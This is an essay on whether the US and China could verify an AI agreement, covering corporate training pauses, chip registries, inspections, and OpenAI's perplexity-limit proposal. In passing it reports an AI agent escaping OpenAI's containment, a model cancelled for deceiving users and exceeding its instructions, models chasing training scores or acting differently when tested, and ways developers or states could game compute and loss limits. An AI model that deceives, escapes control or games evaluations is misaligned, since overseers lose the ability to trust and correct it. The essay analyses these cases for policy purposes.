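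OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026). That is plausible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and soon afterwards OpenAI canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions more than the previous version. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services kept running, and the pause lasted only 11 days.

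Foreign governments could not have confirmed OpenAI's pause while it was happening. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after the escape. It restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought training might still be paused when it was running at full speed. A data center training a new model also looks much like one answering customers' questions, according to The New Indian Express. Two American evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, but even they had not verified all the repairs.

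Self-protection is the simplest explanation for the pause. A company whose agent has just escaped has good reason to find the flaw before something worse escapes, even if it cares nothing about its rivals or anyone else. A careless company might have kept going, so the pause is some evidence that OpenAI takes containment seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the company would stop when nothing had gone wrong.

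The summer pauses had raised the same question. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter on "pacing the frontier". One popular commentator welcomed them but asked the companies to act next time before "any absurd loss of control events".

Chinese coverage of OpenAI's September pause treated it as a response to accidents. Citing the state broadcaster CCTV, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped after a series of loss-of-control incidents and that this was its second halt in three months. The article did not present the pause as a concession to China, which is reasonable because OpenAI had not offered it as one.

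#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November answers part of that objection. Dario Amodei said the company would start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. He said no incident had caused the delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

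Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would give up about as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier.

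The delay was only a partial stop, because Anthropic kept improving and selling its existing models and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A skeptic in Beijing could complain, as the Reagan administration did about Gorbachev's moratorium, that the delay began just after a busy period. Six weeks is also short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, at about 12 percent of one year and 6 percent of two. In the earlier example of a trial agreement, cheats would refuse to take part only once the stakes reached about 35 percent of those in the main agreement.

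Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. This is largely right, but the post also contains the best evidence that the delay is real, which is that Anthropic listed it as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits and penalties, so Anthropic had more to lose by lying there than in an essay. A Chinese official would still have to trust American courts to punish a lie.

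Commercial motives are harder to rule out. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Fudan University researchers, noted in June that Anthropic had called for a slowdown days after filing confidentially to sell shares. The November essay appeared 11 days after the shares began trading, and they rose 15.9 percent that day. Some of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the stock at that day's close. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster, but this doesn't prove that it cost nothing. They may have thought that better security justified a six-week delay, or that a reputation for caution would help the company under future regulation.

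Anthropic has held models back before. Amodei said in 2025 that the company kept back its first model for about six months, at a commercial cost (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). It also withheld Mythos from general release for much of the first half of 2026. This history makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its caution for the stock market. January will be a better test, since Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. A second postponement, after competitors had released stronger models, would cost much more than the first.

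#### What Beijing could learn from a company's pause

In early October, thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* urged Anthropic to respond to OpenAI's canceled release by holding back its own strongest new models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI caught up. This would have resembled Osgood's strategy, but between companies instead of governments. The two companies share a city, evaluators and many friends, so they can interpret each other's gestures far better than Beijing can.

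Neither pause binds Washington, which for a foreign government is the weakness of any company's offer. The American government did not order the pauses or promise to protect them, and it could ask another company to go faster. Amodei's November essay also supported three bills on chip controls, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, so the Chinese objection to his September plan still applies.

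### What the two governments could do

The table lists some acts that could serve as costly signals, none of which either government has agreed to.

| Act | Why a cheat would find it expensive | What the government would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Washington sells China a fixed number of better chips | It gives up part of the lead that it hopes to exploit | China uses the chips for weapons or a stronger model |
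| Either government admits foreign inspectors to a data center | They might find forbidden training | The inspectors learn commercial or military secrets |
| Beijing stops companies from copying American models through fake accounts | Its companies lose a shortcut | They fall further behind, and Beijing seems to admit past copying |
| Beijing makes companies delay and test their strongest open-weight models | It gives up users and influence abroad | American models win those users |
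| Either government warns the other of serious software flaws | It loses a way into the other's computers | The rival attacks others before they can repair the flaw |

Relaxing chip controls would address China's main complaint, but the number of chips sold would matter a great deal. Washington already allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China and takes a 25 percent surcharge on them. In July the official responsible for the controls told Congress that the number sold was "trivial", according to Hindustan Times. Sales like these earn money and give up almost nothing, so they do little to convince Beijing that Washington is willing to cooperate. A large sale would be more convincing, but the United States could not take the chips back if relations broke down. Suspending the November rule on remote access would be safer but less convincing, because Washington could cut off the access again.

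The INF Treaty suggests that letting inspectors in convinces a rival more than matching numbers does. But a single visit would prove little about AI. Chinese inspectors at OpenAI in late September could have confirmed that one group of computers had stopped training, but not that another group in a different state had. Americans in a Chinese data center would face the same limit. Each government would also have to admit people it suspects of spying, and explain this to its own security services.

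Governments would give up less by sharing software flaws, and could start sooner. A government that mainly wants to protect its own networks loses little by telling its rival about a flaw in software that both countries use, while one that was saving the flaw for an attack loses the chance to use it. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate 12 possible subjects for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks, and one of these was using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Seven people from one man's contacts are a very small sample, but they had all seen such talks fail. The main limitation of sharing flaws is that a government can share the less useful ones and keep the best without its rival ever knowing.

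Gorbachev's acceptance of Reagan's 1981 proposal suggests that a government could also take up something its rival has already asked for. Beijing could publicly agree to the exchange Bessent proposed of methods for testing models before release, and name a Chinese model that it would test first. Washington could submit an American model to the shared evaluations that a Chinese research academy proposed in the summer. These acts would not require much sacrifice, but each government would find it hard to dismiss a proposal that its own side had made.

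A crackdown on fake accounts may be the most informative step Beijing could take, since American companies could check it in their own records without sending anyone to China. The problem seen after the 2015 agreement could recur, however. If the number of suspicious accounts fell, Anthropic and OpenAI would not know at first whether the copying had stopped or the operators had learned to hide. They could learn more by watching the Chinese models. If those models kept acquiring the traits of each new American release within weeks, the copying would probably be continuing.

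## What an AI agreement could check

A Chinese crackdown on fake accounts would show up in American companies' own records, but most other promises about AI concern events inside the country making the promise. Before choosing between satellites and inspectors, negotiators have to decide what an outsider would see if a government kept its promise, and what would look different if it didn't.

### What compliance would look like

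A government can check whether a rival's incident warning arrives within an agreed number of hours. It can't confirm that a silent rival had nothing to report, but it can compare the warnings it receives with the incidents it finds itself. Suppose American investigators trace ten serious incidents in a year to runaway Chinese agents, and Beijing had already warned Washington of eight. Beijing is then probably reporting most incidents, although with only ten cases the true rate could be anywhere from under half to nearly all. The comparison also needs a definition of an incident and a reporting deadline, which the September agreement lacks.

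To show that it tested a model before release, a developer could send the other government its test results and a fingerprint of the model, a short number that a standard formula computes from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Once the developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the fingerprint, confirm that the developer tested this exact model, and repeat the tests. Outsiders see only the answers of a closed model such as Claude, so someone inside the company would have to confirm that customers are using the tested version.

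A cap on training limits how many arithmetic operations can be used to make a model. Outsiders can't observe those operations directly, but they can estimate the chips, electricity and time required.

A ban on a military use of AI is the hardest promise to turn into something inspectors can check. If two governments promised that a human would approve every strike, inspectors would have to confirm that the officer could have decided otherwise, and a log of button presses cannot show that. The armed forces under inspection would also keep the log.

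### Why missiles are easier to count

The inspectors who checked the INF Treaty had to account for about 2,700 missiles. Each was a large object from a known factory and could not be restored once destroyed. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. They fit on a drive the size of a phone, and someone with a fast connection can copy them in about half an hour. Inspectors who watch a company delete a model therefore can't tell from the deletion whether other copies exist.

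Inspectors would also find it harder to interpret what they saw. The same chips can train a model or serve customers, and the same model can help someone find software flaws to fix or to exploit. A company can also update a model an hour after the inspectors leave and change how it behaves.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on the chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early design with three parts. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of each training run detailed enough to show how it produced those weights. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Shavit wanted to give governments high confidence that nobody was training a forbidden model, without affecting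 consumer computers or revealing companies' models and data.

Later researchers have mostly added to this outline. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. Some are features of the chips, some are separate devices attached to them, and some depend on people. The layers are meant to be largely independent. This matters because if each layer caught half of all cheating and they were fully independent, the six together would catch about 98 percent.

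*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is also fairly optimistic that governments could check many kinds of agreement without a scientific breakthrough, although someone would first have to build and test the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more cautious about the technology. It finds that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centers can often take their place. How soon an agreement could work therefore depends partly on how much access governments will allow.

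### How big a forbidden training run would be

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. A single chip would therefore need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Finishing it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 29,000 chips.

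Including its share of the servers and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole site needs roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 33,000 American homes use. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost almost $900 million.

A lower cap makes the forbidden run smaller and easier to hide.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
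| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A cheat could also use fewer chips by taking longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so all these figures fall as hardware improves.

In 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The 290 chips in the bottom row would fit in one room, so the agreement has to cover very small clusters. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat who stayed below that limit would have to wait years or combine many small clusters.

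### Six ways to check

#### Chip registries

A registry gives each advanced chip an identity number at the factory and records every sale and move. Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips to confirm they are where their owners say. Very few factories can make these chips, so a registry could start with next year's production, and the paperwork would cost little compared with the chips.

The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem, especially the smuggled ones. American export records also don't cover the chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei, so Beijing would have to disclose those factories' records.

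Small errors in a registry can be serious. If a country has ten million advanced chips and inspectors cannot account for 1 percent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time.

#### Satellites and power monitoring

A 40-megawatt data center needs transformers, power lines and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph all of these, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Governments already own such satellites and cameras and do not need the host country's permission to use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence-gathering rather than inspectors on the ground.

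A photograph can show a large building that uses a lot of power, but not what its computers are doing. Photographs are also less useful if a developer spreads training across many smaller sites, which Baker and colleagues say is becoming more practical. They suggest looking at suppliers too, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, and the companies that sell those parts know who has bought them.

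#### Data-center inspection

Inspectors can count chips, compare identity numbers with the registry and see how the machines connect to each other. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking data centers against their building plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear facilities. This could reveal a hidden room full of chips. Most data centers already have security cameras, and inspectors could use them between visits to see whether anyone had moved the chips or tampered with monitoring equipment.

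Inspectors should also ask whether the owner's explanation makes sense. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious if a leading AI company said it had used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

Inspectors don't have to check every chip to detect misuse. Suppose the owner misuses 1 percent of the chips it has declared, and inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that they miss every misused chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. These odds are nearly the same whether the owner has declared 50,000 chips or five million.

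A larger stock does mean that a cheat needs a smaller share of the chips. A forbidden run that uses 29,000 chips takes up 2.9 percent of a declared stock of one million, and about 100 checks would probably find it. The same run takes up only 0.29 percent of ten million chips, so inspectors would need about 1,030 checks for the same chance of finding it. They would need twice as many if each check detected misuse only half the time. The rate of checking also matters. At three checks a day, inspectors would have a 78 percent chance of catching misuse of 1 percent of the chips by the middle of a 100-day run.

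This calculation covers only declared chips, because inspectors draw their sample from the owner's list. A chip that isn't on the list can't be selected, whether inspectors check 300 chips or 3,000. Only registries, satellites, suppliers' records and informants can help to find it.

Inspectors could do simple counts today if the host let them in. Their salaries would be trivial compared with the price of a data center. The main drawback is what they might learn during a visit, and the IAEA study recommends that they visit only the largest clusters.

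#### Records that inspectors can partly re-run

A training run is a long series of small changes to the model's weights. In the second part of Shavit's design, the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. An inspector can then start from one saved state, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next saved state. The snapshots from the chips show whether these records describe the work the chips actually did.

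Inspectors could check a training run by re-running only a random sample of it. Suppose the developer divides the run into 10,000 stretches and has falsified 1 percent of them. Re-running 300 stretches would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one fake, and would take 3 percent of the original computing. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the check would need about 870 chips for 100 days, or 8,700 chips for ten days. Storing the saved states might take a few million dollars' worth of hard drives.

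The technique is not ready to settle a dispute between governments. Two runs of the same computation can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, so an inspector has to accept a close match. Researchers have not yet worked out how close it must be. Both governments would also have to trust the computers used for the re-run. Even a perfect record of one run does not rule out that the developer was doing another one somewhere else.

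#### Devices that report how chips are used

A device inside or beside a chip could record the chip's activity and send a summary to inspectors. When thousands of chips train one model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips used to answer customers' questions mostly communicate with a small group of nearby chips. Measuring this traffic could therefore help inspectors tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers.

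In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. Much of the work is producing answers, so from outside the training can look a lot like serving customers.

These devices need several more years of development, because they have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and unlimited time. The manufacturer has to be trustworthy too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, though Nvidia denied there were any. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept a monitoring device from the other's country that its own engineers have not taken apart. If each device cost $300, or 1 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip, equipping a million chips would cost $300 million.

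#### Whistleblowers

People can reveal plans and secret projects that no instrument would find. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program from a defector. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs could still work when a developer splits its training among small clusters.

If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 percent. AI agents are doing a growing share of the work in leading laboratories, so a secret project may need fewer people. This is a serious weakness in relying on insiders to report violations, a method that otherwise looks very attractive.

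Governments can start whistleblower programs immediately and cheaply, but the informants take most of the risk. An American engineer who reports a violation might lose their career, while a Chinese engineer who reports one to a foreign government could go to prison for espionage (as could an American who passed secrets to Beijing). A rival could also send false reports.

The table compares the six methods. The ratings are rough judgments, because no AI agreement yet uses any of them.

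| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries | Who holds advanced chips | Soon for new chips, years for old ones | Record-keeping and spot checks |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large sites and their electricity use | Now | Low, as governments have the equipment |
| Data-center inspection | Chips at declared sites | Now, for simple counts | Exposure of secrets |
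| Partial re-runs | Whether a run matches its records | After more research and trials | A few percent of the run's computing |
| Monitoring devices | How chips are used | After several years of development | Design, secure manufacture and installation |
| Whistleblowers | Intentions and hidden projects | Now, but much harder in China | Danger to the informant |

### Why compute limits weaken

A limit of 10²⁶ operations restrains developers only as long as they need that many operations to build a dangerous model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take 3,600 in two years and about 450 in four. By then, the power needed would have fallen from 40 megawatts to less than one, and satellites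 could no longer detect the training.

Progress may now be faster than that. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The models' average prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Nine months at the new rate brings about as much improvement as five years at the old one.

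This doesn't prove that methods alone improved so quickly. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its early training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and much larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting long-term research and investment in compute for most of the change and automation for a smaller part. A compute cap would have slowed OpenAI down if larger runs caused much of the improvement, but would have had much less effect if better methods did. Published prediction errors can't show which was the case without figures for the compute used for each model.

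Anthropic has supplied better evidence. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, including models that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed all the models below that number. Laws in California and New York use the same number to decide which models need special safety measures. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would put more of its own models under the rules, so it had no obvious reason to understate its compute to escape them.

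Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A limit on a country's total stock of chips, or on the share it devotes to AI research, should therefore stay useful longer than a limit on one run. These broader limits would, however, restrict a lot of harmless computing, and they would freeze the American lead in chips unless the United States accepted a proportionally larger cut.

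### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If compute is becoming a poor measure of ability, an agreement could try to limit ability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do this on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman included it in a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

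Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity, or loss, is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a sample of its own computer code, and a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, which nobody had predicted from the loss. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about 50 percent.

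Under the proposal, companies would promise not to train past an agreed loss until they reach a concrete safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

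OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Both decisions are urgent if Pachocki is right about the next range. OpenAI's unreleased November model scores 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and colleagues calculated, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

#### Comparing one company's score with another's

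A model's loss depends on the text and on how the company divides it into tokens. Suppose two models each need 500 bits of information to reconstruct a 1,000-byte file. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they score 2 and 2.5 bits per token, although they predict the file equally well. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes solves this, because both models then score 0.5 bits per byte.

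Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own sample and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The test was easy for Microsoft because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI. Anthropic measures its models differently. Its most capable internal model scores 0.225, but nobody can tell by comparing that with 0.732 which company would reach a common limit first.

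#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's figures "in kind", giving outsiders a rare look at two competitors' progress within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after its first stage of training. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models, along with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

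| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

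Pachocki had already admitted this weakness, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the figures are a stronger argument against limiting loss alone than against OpenAI's full plan. But the weakness could be severe. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an existing base model may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn it into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

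Kaplan also worries that companies could make their loss look worse than it should. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company close to the limit could choose training methods that raised the loss without hurting the final product. To make a finished model look less capable, by contrast, the company would have to make the product worse or tell a lie that auditors might uncover. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. They expect competent auditors to catch flagrant cheating by reading the training code and data and by trying to draw out hidden abilities. They are less sure about honest changes of method that happen to raise the loss, because it may be unclear whether those count as cheating.

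Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with stronger foundations behaved better, with misbehavior scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

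Four models from one company are weak evidence for such a general claim. Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so some of its good behavior may have been a response to the test. The opposite danger is that a model with a stronger foundation can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which is what worries OpenAI. Kaplan thinks companies can use the same improved models to build stronger monitors. Neither company has published evidence that settles which danger is greater.

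Kaplan would combine several measures instead of setting a single limit, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access like that of employees would check these measures, and companies would wait before using a new model to build its successor, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. This covers more of the danger, but companies will probably disagree more about several measures than about one.

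Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If one company then broke the limit, or a thief stole the methods, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. A government that had relied on the limit would have very little time to react.

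#### Whether governments could use such a limit

OpenAI proposes shared standards without calling for tighter chip controls on China, so its proposal avoids the Chinese critics' strongest argument against Amodei's plan. The technology publication 机器之心 covered the exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan as a technical debate about how to measure AI, not as containment. 机器之心 does not speak for the government, but its coverage was very different from Global Times' response to Amodei.

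Rival governments would find it much harder to check the limit than to agree on a formula. Inspectors would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, a test text that both countries considered fair, and some assurance that the company had no better model elsewhere. Anyone can measure a base model that a Chinese company has published, but outsiders can't measure the one it is training now.

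Outsiders can observe chips and electricity use fairly easily, but these are becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A model's loss and its results on capability tests are a better guide, but inspectors need access to the company to measure them. An agreement could use both kinds of evidence by limiting total computing, which outsiders can partly check, and testing the models at the largest declared sites.

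### What governments could check now, later and perhaps never

Governments can already check two of the promises, at least in part. They can make regular test calls on an incident channel and compare warnings with their own discoveries. They can also confirm that a company tested an open-weight model before publishing it. Satellites can already find most very large data centers, so a cap on the size of new ones would be a reasonable early promise.

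A cap on training would take longer to verify. With generous access, inspectors could begin counting chips at declared sites within months, but they would need working devices or re-run records to know what the chips had been doing. They would also need a registry both governments trusted to say much about undeclared chips. A few years seems plausible if the two governments start funding the work soon. If they wait until they have signed a cap, the work will fall in the period when each has the most reason to worry about the other.

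Tests of unreleased models depend more on who runs them than on equipment, because American evaluators alone would not convince Beijing. A team of American, Chinese and third-country specialists could start with one model, using methods both governments already know.

Governments may never be able to check some promises convincingly. Nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. Inspectors also couldn't reliably enforce a ban on research into better training methods, since a few people can have an important idea without using many chips. MIRI's draft agreement would ban some research anyway and rely on several kinds of evidence to enforce the ban.

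Even a voluntary promise to limit AI research can be hard to check. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, but the wait does not apply to safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. An evaluator could read the company's records, but they might not settle the question, because a single experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and government inspectors would have the same trouble classifying the research.

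A promise to keep weapons under human control probably can't be fully checked. Governments could instead promise something more visible, such as keeping a radio link on every armed drone so that an operator can call off an attack. Inspectors could check that the radio was there, but not that anyone would be monitoring it in a war. Jamming the signal would also give both armies a strong reason to let drones attack without human control.

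## Why states refuse inspection and how it could reveal less

The stronger checks on an AI agreement need the host government's permission. A government that intends to comply may still refuse, because inspectors who can see whether it is cheating can usually see other things too.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments often keep building weapons when an agreed limit would save both sides a lot of money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is incomplete, since a government could prove its honesty by letting its rival look anywhere at any time. According to the paper, governments refuse such inspections because the rival would also learn how to fight them better.

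In their model, one government could arm in secret, while another watches it and may respond by attacking or by arming too. Inspections have to meet two conditions. Inspectors must have a good enough chance of catching a cheat to make cheating unattractive. They also must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the deal. If *t* is the least openness that deters cheating and *s* is the most openness that is safe for the host, a deal that relies on inspections is possible only when

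*t* ≤ *s*.

Suppose openness is measured as the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time. In the earlier example where racing alone had the best outcome, each government kept the deal if that chance was at least 0.5, so this is *t*. If the most openness the host can safely allow, *s*, is 0.4, there is no deal. A method that finds just as much cheating but exposes fewer secrets might raise *s* to 0.7, and then any openness between 0.5 and 0.7 would work.

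The value of *t* is higher when cheating would be quick or decisive. It is also higher when the agreed limit is very low, because a few hidden nuclear weapons matter more under a total ban than when each side may keep a hundred. The value of *s* is lower when the host keeps other secrets at the same site. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

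By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. His officials still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programs and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

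Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Those limits would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning its small stocks of war material.

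In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, then concluded that the United States could not accept them on its own territory. They later settled for narrower access and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing details of the other missiles made there.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. A government that plans to cheat can also complain about spying, so recordings of private discussions, such as the captured tapes of Saddam's meetings, are better evidence of why it refuses inspection than what officials tell inspectors.

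### Why AI is a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements depend on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and economies use the technology. A nuclear plant can make fuel for electricity or for bombs, so inspectors have to look closely. But nuclear technology has few uses, and a close look at a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military concern.

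Governments have made almost no agreements on widespread technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

The same chips in a data center can help a student with an essay and, a second later, help an officer find targets in a photograph. Inspectors would have to examine the work itself to tell the two uses apart, which raises *t*. They might see military secrets in the process, which lowers *s*.

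| What an inspector might learn | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it |
| Training methods | Build similar models sooner or with fewer chips |
| Military workloads | Work out what the armed forces are planning and where they depend on AI |
| Weak points in power, cooling and networks | Sabotage the site or break into its computers |

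Model weights are large files, so guards can stop an inspector from carrying them out, but a training method may be one good idea that an inspector can remember. The location of a data center is less sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Details of a site's weak points could be more dangerous to reveal, because they could help a rival attack it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a country facing defeat in a race to superintelligence might attack its rival's data centers before the rival finished.

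Many of the secrets belong to companies, which may also oppose inspections. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

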